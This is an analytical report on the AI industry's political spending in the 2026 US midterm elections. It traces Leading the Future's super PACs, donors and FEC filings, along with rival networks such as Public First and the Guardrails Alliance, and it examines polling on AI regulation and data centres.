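Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* described Build American AI as the part of the network that would promote the industry's legislative agenda instead of candidates. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* reported that in late November 2025 Build American AI began a $10 million campaign of television, digital and social media ads for what Leamer called "a uniform national approach to AI". The campaign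 began during the failed attempt to put preemption into the defence bill, a couple of weeks before Trump's executive order. Trump had called for a single federal standard before the ads began, so they can't have been the source of his position.

It is unclear who paid for the campaign. Leading the Future had given Build American AI only $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to FEC records cited by Transformer. Either other donors covered most of the $10 million or much of it was still unspent then. By the end of August 2026 the nonprofit had about $50 million in cash, more than the $31.5 million the lead super PAC had reported two months earlier.

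Build American AI also recruited supporters, following the example of Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit founded by Coinbase. Stand With Crypto gave candidates letter grades and organised people to call their representatives, which made crypto policy look like something ordinary voters cared about, not just a few executives. Build American AI sent candidates a questionnaire on AI policy and gathered more than 500,000 sign-ups, which it described as a grassroots movement. Transformer estimated that Build American AI had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads asking people to sign up, or roughly a dollar per sign-up. Most of the sign-ups are from real people, but some of the ads said only that "Congress must act now", so a person could sign up believing they were asking for more regulation.

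In August 2026 the nonprofit turned to data centres, which had become unpopular in many of the places where companies wanted to build them. It planned a multimillion-dollar campaign starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, and cited Texas, where the governor wanted data centres to pay for their own infrastructure, as a model for other states. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that it announced a new super PAC at the same time, Building the Future, to support and oppose state and federal candidates. The new committee began advertising only in mid-October, spent $2.5 million and raised nothing from outside donors, by Citation Needed's count.

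### The first two targets

The network chose Alex Bores as the first candidate to oppose. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Bores (2026) recalled in the Nation that he heard the news on 16 November 2025. The network first promised to spend "millions" against him, and three weeks later said it would spend at least $10 million.

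Moffatt and Vlasto accused Bores of trying to "handcuff" AI development in New York and nationwide, according to Transformer. But the RAISE Act had already passed, and keeping Bores out of Congress would not repeal it. Bores thought the network was really addressing other politicians, and told Lapowsky that it had announced its plans so early mainly to "scare anyone else from taking action".

The timing supports him, because the primary was seven months away and a super PAC that cared only about beating Bores might have kept quiet until it was ready to advertise, to give him less time to prepare and raise money. But an early threat can also scare off a candidate's donors and endorsers, so it would have had some use within the race too.

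Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the first ad focused on Bores's wish to regulate AI at the state level. In an earlier Gallup poll, 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain AI safety rules even if this slowed development, so the ad was an odd way to win over voters. It made much more sense as a message to state legislators, who could see what Bores had done to prompt the attack. According to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), Bores had expected attacks with little connection to AI policy. Later ads attacked him over the immigration work of his former employer, the data company Palantir, even though Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's backers.

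Threatening Bores publicly also helped him by bringing him national attention, which few state legislators get for a bill on AI developers' safety plans. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the large technology companies, congratulated him on becoming the first target and argued that the attacks strengthened his reputation on AI safety.

Governor Hochul had still not decided whether to sign the RAISE Act when Think Big began advertising in December, with an initial $118,350. Shortly afterwards, Transformer reported that she was considering a weaker version, which she later signed. The ads may have added to the pressure on her, but she had her own objections to the bill's wording, and California had just enacted a milder law that she could copy. In 2026 Leading the Future endorsed the rewritten RAISE Act despite having spent millions against its sponsor, Bores, so its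 opposition to him evidently did not depend on the final law.

In Texas the network supported Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer who had worked for Senator Ted Cruz and for Elon Musk's super PAC. He was running for an open seat that "leans heavily Republican", according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk PAC's Lawyer Files for Congressional Seat in Texas* (2025), so the primary would probably decide the race. American Mission's ad called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". It never mentioned AI, and the closest reference was a line about investing in American technology to beat China. The committee spent about $372,000 airing the ad, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

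Gober had no AI law to his name, and his statement to CNN was no more specific than the ad. He promised to "champion" innovators and help America win "the global technology race". His example showed other Republicans that general sympathy with the industry could bring them helpful advertising on whatever subject their voters cared about. Starting with a Trump loyalist may also have helped the network's relations with the White House, which disliked its plan to help Democrats as well as Republicans. Gober won his primary in March 2026, and Bores lost in June.

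### Meta's separate super PACs

Meta did not join Leading the Future. The day after the network launched, Meta announced a California super PAC called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, or Meta California. Two Meta executives, Brian Rice and Greg Maurer, led it and were expected to spend tens of millions of dollars on state candidates of either party who opposed AI regulation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*.

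On 23 September Meta added the American Technology Excellence Project to do similar work in other states, again with a budget in the "tens of millions". Republican strategist Brian Baker and the Democratic consulting firm Hilltop Public Solutions would run it. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) lists its aims as defending American technology companies, promoting AI and putting parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. The last aim reflects Meta's ownership of social networks, which states were regulating well before they began regulating AI models.

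Leading the Future and Meta objected to many of the same state laws. Leading the Future mainly wanted members of Congress who would override those laws, while Meta wanted state legislators who would not pass them, though Leading the Future had also promised to set up state super PACs. Meta's approach was a sensible precaution after the Senate's 99–1 vote, since states would keep passing laws as long as Congress failed to agree on preemption. But it meant watching 50 legislatures, with new bills every year. A federal law could settle much of AI regulation at once, but unless it was very broad, Meta would still need allies in the states on data centres and children's use of social media.

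## The January 2026 filings: what was raised and who gave it

Leading the Future filed its first accounts with the FEC on 30 January 2026. According to NOTUS, the network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, counting its affiliated super PACs and nonprofits, and had $70 million in cash. The accounts showed far less, with $50.3 million received by the lead committee. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the totals for all the super PACs at $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in cash.

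The $125 million was the network's own count of contributions and commitments. The FEC reports, which are the only figures outsiders can check, leave out the nonprofits and any money donors had promised but not yet paid.

Some descriptions of the network nevertheless treat the $125 million as money already donated. In a complaint to the FEC in May, Campaign Legal Center (2026), a group that favours stricter rules on political money, wrote that a few wealthy investors "have spent over $125 million funding" the network. The super PACs had reported about $76 million in donations by then. Similarly, when the network launched in August 2025, Moore reported that it had amassed $100 million, although it had received $25.1 million.

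The network had good reason to publicise the larger figure. A legislator weighing an AI bill wants to know how much the network could spend against them by November. A pledge is almost as good as cash for that purpose, but only if it is reliable, and legislators had no way to tell how reliable these pledges were.

### Adding up the super PACs' accounts

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers 15 August to 31 December 2025. The committee took in $50.1 million in donations and $210,579 in bank interest, for a total of $50.3 million. Its two affiliates raised another $750,000 from outside the network. The investor Ron Conway gave Think Big $500,000, and a company belonging to Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale gave American Mission $250,000. That brings the network's donations to $50.85 million, in line with Bloomberg Government's total.

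Think Big and American Mission also received $5 million each from Leading the Future on 15 December. Those transfers aren't part of the total because the money was already counted as donations to Leading the Future.

| | Donations from outside the network, 2025 | Cash on hand, 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50.1 million | $39.3 million |
| Think Big | $0.5 million | Nearly $5.4 million |
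| American Mission | $0.25 million | About $5 million |
| All three super PACs | $50.85 million | $49.6 million |
| The network's own figures | $125 million, including commitments and nonprofits | $70 million |

NOTUS gives American Mission's cash on hand as $5.25 million in one place and $5 million in another. The higher figure equals the committee's total receipts, so it could be right only if the committee had spent nothing. About $5 million fits the combined total better.

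The accounts also balance. The three committees took in $51.06 million from outside, including interest. Leading the Future paid $1.04 million to recipients other than the two super PACs, which leaves $50.02 million. The combined cash was about $0.4 million lower, and the affiliates' first small ad purchases would explain the difference. If the network really had $70 million, the other $20 million was not in these committees.

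### What could fill the gaps

The missing $20 million is most likely at Build American AI, the network's nonprofit. NOTUS notes that a nonprofit that runs only issue ads has to report its total fundraising just once a year, to the tax authorities. So in January 2026 nobody outside the network could have looked up how much Build American AI had raised.

Later events make this explanation more plausible. Build American AI held roughly $50 million by the end of August 2026, and very little of it can have come from the lead committee, whose reports to the end of March list only one donation to the nonprofit, of $500,000. The nonprofit must therefore have had other large donors, although they may not have paid by December 2025. The network could also have counted money in state-level committees, or pledges it expected to receive within weeks.

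The fundraising gap is larger, at about $74 million. Two later donations of $25 million each may account for $50 million of it. Andreessen and Horowitz gave a second $25 million in February. The Brockmans had a second $25 million outstanding, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff in the autumn he had no plans to give it.

If the network counted both as commitments, about $24 million remains. If Build American AI had raised that $24 million by the end of 2025 and spent $4 million of it, it would have had $20 million left, and both the $125 million and $70 million figures would be correct.

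| | Raised or pledged | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Super PACs, from FEC reports | $51 million | $50 million |
| Andreessen and Horowitz's second donation | $25 million | None yet |
| The Brockmans' second donation | $25 million | None |
| Build American AI, by assumption | $24 million | $20 million |
| Total | $125 million | $70 million |

This is only a guess. The assumed figures for Build American AI are the ones needed to make the totals match, so the match is not evidence for them. The nonprofit's 2025 annual return could test the guess because it must include total revenue, but it would not show who gave the money.

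### The $500,000 for Build American AI

NOTUS also reported that Leading the Future had given $5 million each to Think Big, American Mission and Build American AI. That can't be right, because the three transfers would total $15 million and Leading the Future itself paid out only $11,039,408 in all of 2025.

Subtracting the $10 million for the two super PACs leaves $1,039,408. Of that, $539,408 went to the committee's own running costs, and $500,000 was a donation to Build American AI, dated 9 October 2025 and listed on the filing's last page.

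The running costs were small for an organisation with $50 million. About $386,000 went to Prusik Partners, a consulting firm in Henderson, Nevada, mainly for management, strategy and legal fees, and another $89,000 was spent on a poll. The lead committee bought no ads itself.

### The donors

The super PACs' reports name seven donors, counting each of the Brockmans separately. Through November 2026 the public record contained no others.

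| Donor | Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | 22 August 2025 | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| Ben Horowitz | 22 August 2025 | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| Perplexity | 22 August 2025 | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| Greg Brockman | 12 September 2025 | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| Anna Brockman | 12 September 2025 | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
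| Ron Conway | 21 October 2025 | Think Big | $500,000 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | By 31 December 2025 | American Mission | $250,000 |
| Marc Andreessen | 11 February 2026 | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| Ben Horowitz | 11 February 2026 | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| Total | | | $75.85 million |

Andreessen's and Horowitz's donations came through their firm. On each date, A16Z Capital Management, a company at Andreessen Horowitz's address in Menlo Park, made one payment of $25 million. The reports list the full payment, then list half of it again for each founder. Adding up every line would count this money twice and give a 2025 total of $75.1 million instead of $50.1 million. The arrangement also explains why some journalists describe the money as the firm's and others as the founders'.

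Leading the Future received no small donations in the period covered by its first two FEC reports. In both, the line for donors who give too little for the committee to list by name is zero. People who signed up with Build American AI paid nothing, and Leading the Future had no need to ask them for money.

### What the donors stood to gain

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes Andreessen Horowitz as one of the venture capital firms most heavily invested in AI. A venture capital firm makes most of its profit from the few start-ups that grow very large, so it benefits when they can sell nationwide without changing their products for each state. Colorado's original AI Act was broad enough that it could have affected many such companies. California's and New York's laws on frontier models also matter to the firm because it has a stake in OpenAI. *AI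 Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the network's backers as OpenAI's president and its investors.

The filings do not include the two founders' reasons for giving. The network's leaders, Moffatt and Vlasto, gave NOTUS a general justification in January, writing that leadership in AI would determine the country's economic growth, security and global role, and that legislators must not be "distracted by demagoguery".

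Andreessen and Horowitz had already given $70 million to crypto super PACs in the 2024 cycle. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* counts another $23.8 million from AI-industry donors to Fairshake in the 2026 cycle. Andreessen Horowitz probably gave much of that, since it invests in both AI and crypto and has long been among Fairshake's top donors.

**Greg and Anna Brockman.** Greg Brockman co-founded OpenAI. Campaign Legal Center values the company at close to $1 trillion and says it is moving towards selling shares to the public. OpenAI has direct duties under California's frontier-model law and will soon have them under New York's. Leading the Future's report lists no employer or occupation for Anna Brockman and notes that the committee had asked for the information.

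The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump. Greg Brockman wrote in a January 2026 post that he had become more active in politics to support "policies that advance American innovation" and dialogue between government and the technology industry, according to CNN's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*. He praised the Trump administration for its "growth-focused mindset".

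Even a small effect on policy could repay donations of this size. A law that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would cost its shareholders about $10 billion, more than 130 times what all seven donors gave. The existing state laws on frontier models are unlikely to cost nearly that much, but a future law could be far stricter, and donors with this much at stake would rationally pay a lot to reduce that risk. They may also be sincere, since people who believe that AI will bring enormous benefits are more likely to invest in it and would probably oppose strict rules even without a financial interest.

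Ron Conway, the founder of the investment firm SV Angel, gave Think Big as much as he had given Fairshake before breaking with it over Sherrod Brown. Think Big works only in Democratic races. Lonsdale's company gave to American Mission, the Republican affiliate. The separate committees let donors support the network without paying for ads that help the other party's candidates. The separation is partly cosmetic, because the lead committee can always send more money to whichever affiliate has less.

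Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, which builds AI systems for businesses and government agencies, including in defence. Neither his donation nor Conway's added much to the network's budget. The network may have benefited more from their names, which let it present itself as a coalition of well-known investors from both parties.

**Perplexity**, which makes AI search and browsing products, gave $100,000 three days before the launch. It is the only AI company listed as a donor under its own name.

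Leading the Future received more of the AI industry's federal political money than any other recipient. Citation Needed counts more than $207 million from AI-industry donors to 851 candidates, parties and committees in the 2026 cycle, including $75.1 million to Leading the Future and $42 million to Trump. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million for industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. That total includes money from Anthropic, a rival AI developer that funds Leading the Future's opponents, so it does not measure support for the network's policies.

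### From the second $25 million to December

Andreessen and Horowitz made their second donation 12 days after the January filing. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the first quarter shows no other donor. The committee gave another $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission, sent $3 million to a state committee in Florida, and ended March with $51.1 million.

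The public learned of the donation when the committee filed that report on 15 April, after Texas Republicans had voted in the March primary in which American Mission supported Chris Gober. The January filings had already named the same two donors, so voters missed little. If the money had come from someone new, voters who saw the ads could not have known before the primary.

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that the network was by then claiming to have raised more than $140 million. That was about $15 million more than it had claimed in January, while donors had given the super PACs $25 million since then. The difference makes sense if the January figure already included Andreessen and Horowitz's second donation as a commitment. The additional $15 million would then be new money or new pledges, but no matching donations have appeared in the super PACs' accounts.

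| Announcement | The network's claim | Donations received by its super PACs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, August 2025 | More than $100 million | $25.1 million | About $75 million |
| January 2026 | $125 million | $50.85 million | About $74 million |
| April 2026 | More than $140 million | $75.85 million | About $64 million |

Donors had paid the super PACs about a quarter of the claimed total at the launch and just over half by April. The super PACs apparently received no large donations over the next three months, so they came little closer to the total. According to Axios, Leading the Future began April with $51.1 million, transferred $20 million to its affiliates and ended June with $31.5 million, which is close to what it would have had without new donations.

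Citation Needed says the network had raised $80.8 million by December, which is about $5 million too high because it counts a transfer between two of the super PACs twice. That total adds $75.1 million for Leading the Future, $5.5 million for Think Big and $250,000 for American Mission. But Think Big's $5.5 million includes $5 million that Leading the Future gave it in December 2025; the other $500,000 came from Conway. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), which follows the committee's accounts to 14 October, lists $24.5 million from Leading the Future and only $500,000 from anyone else. Without the double counting, outside donors gave the three super PACs $75.85 million, of which the two affiliates raised $750,000.

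| Source | Disclosed donations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Horowitz | $50 million | 65.9% |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | 33.0% |
| Conway, Lonsdale Enterprises and Perplexity | $0.85 million | 1.1% |

One married couple and the founders of one venture capital firm provided almost 99% of the disclosed money. A network that depends on two sources can decide quickly without having to please a large membership, but it has little to fall back on if either stops giving. When the Brockmans did not make their second donation, the shortfall equaled a third of everything the super PACs had received. Building a broader donor base would have been difficult, because the smaller donors together had given less than $1 million.

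The super PACs still had $34 million between them in their last reports before the election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That was a lot for House races, but much less than the main crypto groups, Fairshake and its allies, had. Those groups had begun the year with nearly $194 million, according to NBC News' *AI, crypto and Trump super PACs stash millions*.

The largest remaining gap in the super PACs' accounts is the source of the $2.5 million that Building the Future spent. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) lists no receipts for the committee, but the accounts it gives end on 30 September, before the committee's ads began. The money may have come from Leading the Future, as it did for the other affiliates, or from a new donor.

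The post-election report, due on 3 December, should settle this and show any other donations made after 14 October. The latest donation on Citation Needed's list in early December was Andreessen and Horowitz's on 11 February, but the list may not yet have included the new reports. The $75.85 million is therefore a firm figure for the super PACs up to mid-October and a minimum for the whole network, since it excludes anything Build American AI raised from its own donors.

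## Critics and the rival network, Public First

Many of Leading the Future's critics objected to how few people were funding it. Campaign Legal Center argued that when a small group of companies and investors dominates the debate about its own regulation, it drowns out everyone else. The organization says super PAC money can affect who can run for office, who wins and how the winner votes. It wants tighter rules on disclosure and coordination, but thinks the real solution is to end unlimited election spending by corporations and billionaires.

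Demand Progress, a campaign group, launched a website in June 2026 that tracks the network's spending on each candidate. The group's policy adviser, Colin McGlynn, accused AI's biggest names of "trying to buy politicians who will kill AI safeguards". Demand Progress' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026) calls the money "dark", although the site's figures come from FEC filings, which list the super PACs' donors. The label fits the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, much better.

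"Buying" politicians could mean changing their votes or helping candidates who already agree with the donors win. Michael Beckel of Issue One, which campaigns against money in politics, described something like the second when he told NPR that this spending "helps shape who is at the table" when Congress writes laws. The network does not deny this, and its leaders, Moffatt and Vlasto, told NOTUS in January that candidates "who grasp the stakes can expect us to help elevate that message".

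QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign by the organisers of a ChatGPT boycott, asks politicians to pledge to reject the network's money. More than 50 groups have joined, including Indivisible and End Citizens United. The pledge is largely symbolic, because a super PAC may not give money to candidates and doesn't need their permission to run ads. A candidate can only disown the help. The campaign also attributes the network to "ChatGPT & Palantir", though the disclosed donors are OpenAI's president and a Palantir co-founder, not the companies.

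### Threats and backlash

The newsletter writer Molly White, like Alex Bores, thought the network's attack on him was aimed mainly at other politicians. She told NPR, in a report Michigan Public carried as *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, that one junior member of Congress would not have much effect on AI law. She expected whichever side won to use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates".

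Vlasto denied that the network opposed state laws, citing its support for New York's rewritten RAISE Act. But the network had spent about $8 million against Bores largely because he pushed for a stronger version, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). A state legislator could reasonably conclude that only mild bills were safe to support.

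The threat did not stop states from legislating. In July Anthropic (2026) welcomed "newly passed laws in several states" that required more transparency from AI developers. Legislators may still have weakened some bills or not introduced others because of the threat, but this would be hard to detect.

Brad Carson, a co-founder of the rival network Public First, predicted in January that Leading the Future's spending would fail. He told NOTUS that the industry could not rely on a complacent public, because AI was "a broad, general-purpose technology that everyone has a view on". The crypto super PAC Fairshake had an easier task in 2024, because few voters had strong opinions about crypto. An industry that voters already distrust can hurt a candidate by supporting them and help one by opposing them. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought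 Leading the Future's attack had given Bores "a nice boost", but Bores still lost.

Sledge found that by late October 2026, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". He may be right, but Fairshake also favoured safe seats in 2024, when it faced no comparable hostility. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Leading the Future answered its critics after the election by promising "a multi-cycle effort".

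### The White House and other Republicans

In October 2025 NBC News reported that the White House was unhappy with the AI industry's donations to Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*. The network's main donors also supported Trump, but the network planned to help Democrats, and Vlasto had worked for two prominent ones. The White House and the network both wanted a national standard in place of state laws, but a Democratic House could obstruct the rest of Trump's agenda even if its members were friendly to AI.

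On 30 March 2026 Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched a rival group, the Innovation Council. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) put its planned budget at $100 million. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the group would "play a critical role" in advancing the president's agenda. Its nonprofit arm, Innovation Council Action, had a scorecard ranking lawmakers by their alignment with Trump on AI, according to Fox News.

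Almost three months later, Transformer could find no record of election spending by the group. One of its officers had filed to dissolve the nonprofit in April and reversed the decision 11 minutes later. The next day he closed a PAC that had listed the same website. A spokesperson said reports of the group's spending plans were still accurate and had never depended on that PAC. The nonprofit could have held $100 million without telling anyone, but any federal campaign ads it bought or donations it made to a federal super PAC should have appeared in FEC records.

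Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* says that Leading the Future pledged $5 million to help Representative Byron Donalds, a Trump ally, become governor of Florida, reportedly to repair the relationship.

Other Republicans thought the industry already had too much freedom. Governors DeSantis and Cox objected in 2025 to overriding state laws without adequate federal rules. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, co-founded Public First and argues that protecting children and workers is not a partisan cause. In July 2026, Public First's nonprofit announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

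### What the polls measured

Critics also argue that the network is working against public opinion. In February, Anthropic (2026) cited a poll, without naming the pollster, in which 69% of Americans said the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI". Gallup had earlier found 80% in favour of keeping safety rules even if they slowed development. Neither question covered whether states or Congress should make the rules, so someone who wants more regulation could favour the RAISE Act, a strong federal law or both.

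Gallup surveyed Americans in March and April 2026, starting with a random sample of 1,000 adults, and found that 71% opposed building data centres in their local area, according to AI Directory. 7% were strongly in favour. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* reports a similar result from Decision Desk, which asked about data centres near people's homes.

In a summer poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of people opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% in the spring. A quarter neither supported nor opposed them, and Annenberg's figure may be lower than the other two because the poll offered that answer. Views on regulating AI barely changed over the same months, so the growing opposition to data centres is poor evidence of growing support for laws like the RAISE Act.

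Polls seem to contradict each other on how much any of this affected votes. The table combines two NBC News polls, cited by Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and Gage, with one by the Republican firm Cygnal, from Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

| Poll of voters | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October 2026 | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
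| NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | How far AI and data centres affected their vote | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% chose AI, the lowest of any option |

Much of the difference comes from how the questions were asked. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call several issues major factors. Someone who expects data centres to raise electricity bills might choose the cost of living in October and still tell an exit pollster that data centres were a major factor. The 1% and 3% figures therefore understate the issue's influence. The 56% figure probably overstates it, because people asked about a particular issue tend to agree that it matters.

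Few voters seem to have changed parties over data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but Democrats did well almost everywhere that year. *Reason* notes that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republican candidates had also turned against data centres.

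Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it listed as defeated had been "boosters" of AI. Showing that they lost because of their support for AI would also require the share of boosters among Republicans who won. Newsweek's scorecard rated congressional Republicans as much friendlier to data centres than Democrats, so many boosters would lose in a bad year for Republicans even if AI didn't affect the vote.

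Voters were much more decisive when they voted on data centres directly. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies among the industries Democrats should crack down on.

A legislator could conclude that most voters would welcome stricter AI laws but few would punish a vote against them. An opponent's $10 million in attack ads is then a serious threat, as crypto's opponents found in 2024. Public First's founders wanted to offer such legislators some protection. Carson promised in June that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards."

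### Public First's money

Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Stewart launched Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. The new network has much the same structure as its rival. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a lead super PAC, also called Public First, works with both. The network also includes a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action.

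The nonprofit Public First Action is much more important to Public First than Build American AI is to Leading the Future's super PACs. Axios reported that in the second quarter of 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC received $3.3 million from the lead super PAC and nearly $10 million from Public First Action. Anyone tracing the money behind Jobs and Democracy PAC's ads can follow most of it only as far as the nonprofit.

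Public First Action announced on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists another $4.9 million raised by the network's lead super PAC, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and just over $2 million from other Anthropic staff. If the announced total is right, more than $50 million came from donors the public can't identify. Carson told CNBC that employees of other AI companies, including OpenAI, had also given.

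Leading the Future is more open about its donors than Public First. FEC reports name the donors of just over half of the $140 million it claimed in April, while under a third of Public First's $80 million had a publicly identified source. Demand Progress's complaint about dark money applies at least as well to Public First, which campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent.

### Anthropic's donations and their conditions

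Anthropic announced its first $20 million donation to Public First Action on 12 February 2026, to "support public education about AI, promote safeguards, and ensure America leads the AI race". The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the donation as money for congressional races. Anthropic's announcement did not rule out that use. On 21 July, Anthropic gave another $20 million and said that Public First Action could not use either donation to influence elections at any level of government.

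The condition may have made little difference to how much Public First could spend on elections. Suppose the nonprofit has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend $20 million on public education and $40 million on elections. If Anthropic then gives $20 million for education alone, the nonprofit can use that money for the education work and spend all $60 million from the other donors on elections, as far as the tax rules for nonprofits allow. Anthropic would have kept its word, but election spending would still have risen by $20 million. The condition would hold election spending down only if the nonprofit used Anthropic's money for education work it would not otherwise have done, or if its other donors had also restricted their gifts.

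Issue ads blur the boundary. A nonprofit can praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI without telling anyone how to vote, and the ad may still affect the election.

### Where the two networks differ

Both networks say they want national AI rules and protections for children online. They disagree mainly about what Congress must do before it overrides state laws. Vlasto told CNBC that Leading the Future wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework", which he considered urgent because companies and the public were adopting AI so quickly. Anthropic says Public First Action opposes preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards".

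Carson does not object to preemption in principle. He told CNBC that if Congress produced a comprehensive federal approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". In theory, a bill could therefore satisfy both networks. If Congress copied California's SB 53 into federal law and blocked similar state laws, Leading the Future might well accept it, because it has already endorsed New York's version. Public First would probably ask for more, since the bill would replace the state rules without strengthening them.

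Public First Action also wants export controls on AI chips and targeted rules against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic went further in July, writing that transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments should verify companies' safety claims, fine companies that break the rules and be able to block a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. Leading the Future has published nothing as specific about the duties it would accept for AI companies.

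### Is Public First serving Anthropic?

Campaign Legal Center considers the donations from Anthropic and from Leading the Future's donors part of the same "influence operation". White told NPR that the conflict "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Citation Needed reports that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its business. Anthropic replies that the policies would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should exempt developers of less powerful models.

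Public First depends on industry money, since most of its known funding comes from Anthropic and its staff. Whether its policies favour Anthropic depends on the policy. Transparency rules would require little new work from Anthropic, because it had a safety framework before California required one. But OpenAI and Google had frameworks too, so the rules would give Anthropic little advantage over its main American rivals.

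Chip controls are a clearer commercial benefit. They would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, though they would also help every other American developer. Anthropic justifies them on national security grounds. A government power to block dangerous models could hurt Anthropic by delaying its products, and Anthropic proposed the idea while preparing to go public. But it might also expect to pass safety tests more easily than its competitors. As with the Brockmans, the donor's financial interests and stated beliefs mostly favor the same policies, so the donations alone can't show which mattered more.

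The donors of the other $50 million are undisclosed. If the money came mainly from Anthropic's investors and employees, Public First's critics are largely right, but if it came from people with no stake in Anthropic, the network has a much broader base than they suggest.

### The Guardrails Alliance

Some opponents of Leading the Future did not want to rely on any AI company. In June 2026 the progressive organisers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC supported by technology workers and labour unions. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, put its budget at $5 million. According to Blavity, Thomas told the New York Times that people could still stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology industry.

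Public First tries to make it safe for politicians to support AI rules, while the Guardrails Alliance tries to make accepting the industry's help a political risk. In October, the alliance began targeting industry-backed Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Guardrails Action, a related group, warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Leading the Future used the same method for the opposite purpose. The alliance had much less money, so it had to hope that voters would hold the industry's support against a candidate once they learned of it.

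## The $5 million for Byron Donalds in Florida

In February 2026, Leading the Future announced that it would spend $5 million to help Republican congressman Byron Donalds become governor of Florida. Donalds was leaving Congress, the only body that can pass the national AI standard the group wanted.

The race still mattered to the network because governors can sign or veto state AI bills unless Congress overrides state law. Florida is the third most populous state, and its governor, Ron DeSantis, was one of the few Republicans campaigning for stricter AI rules. Term limits prevented him from running again. Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026) pointed out that the next governor would have to choose between continuing DeSantis's campaign and siding with President Trump, who wanted a light national standard.

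The other reason was probably that Donalds was Trump's choice for governor. Popular Information reported that the pledge was meant to repair the network's relationship with the White House. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, mentioned neither reason and said that Donalds "understands that Florida's future depends on embracing American innovation".

### DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights

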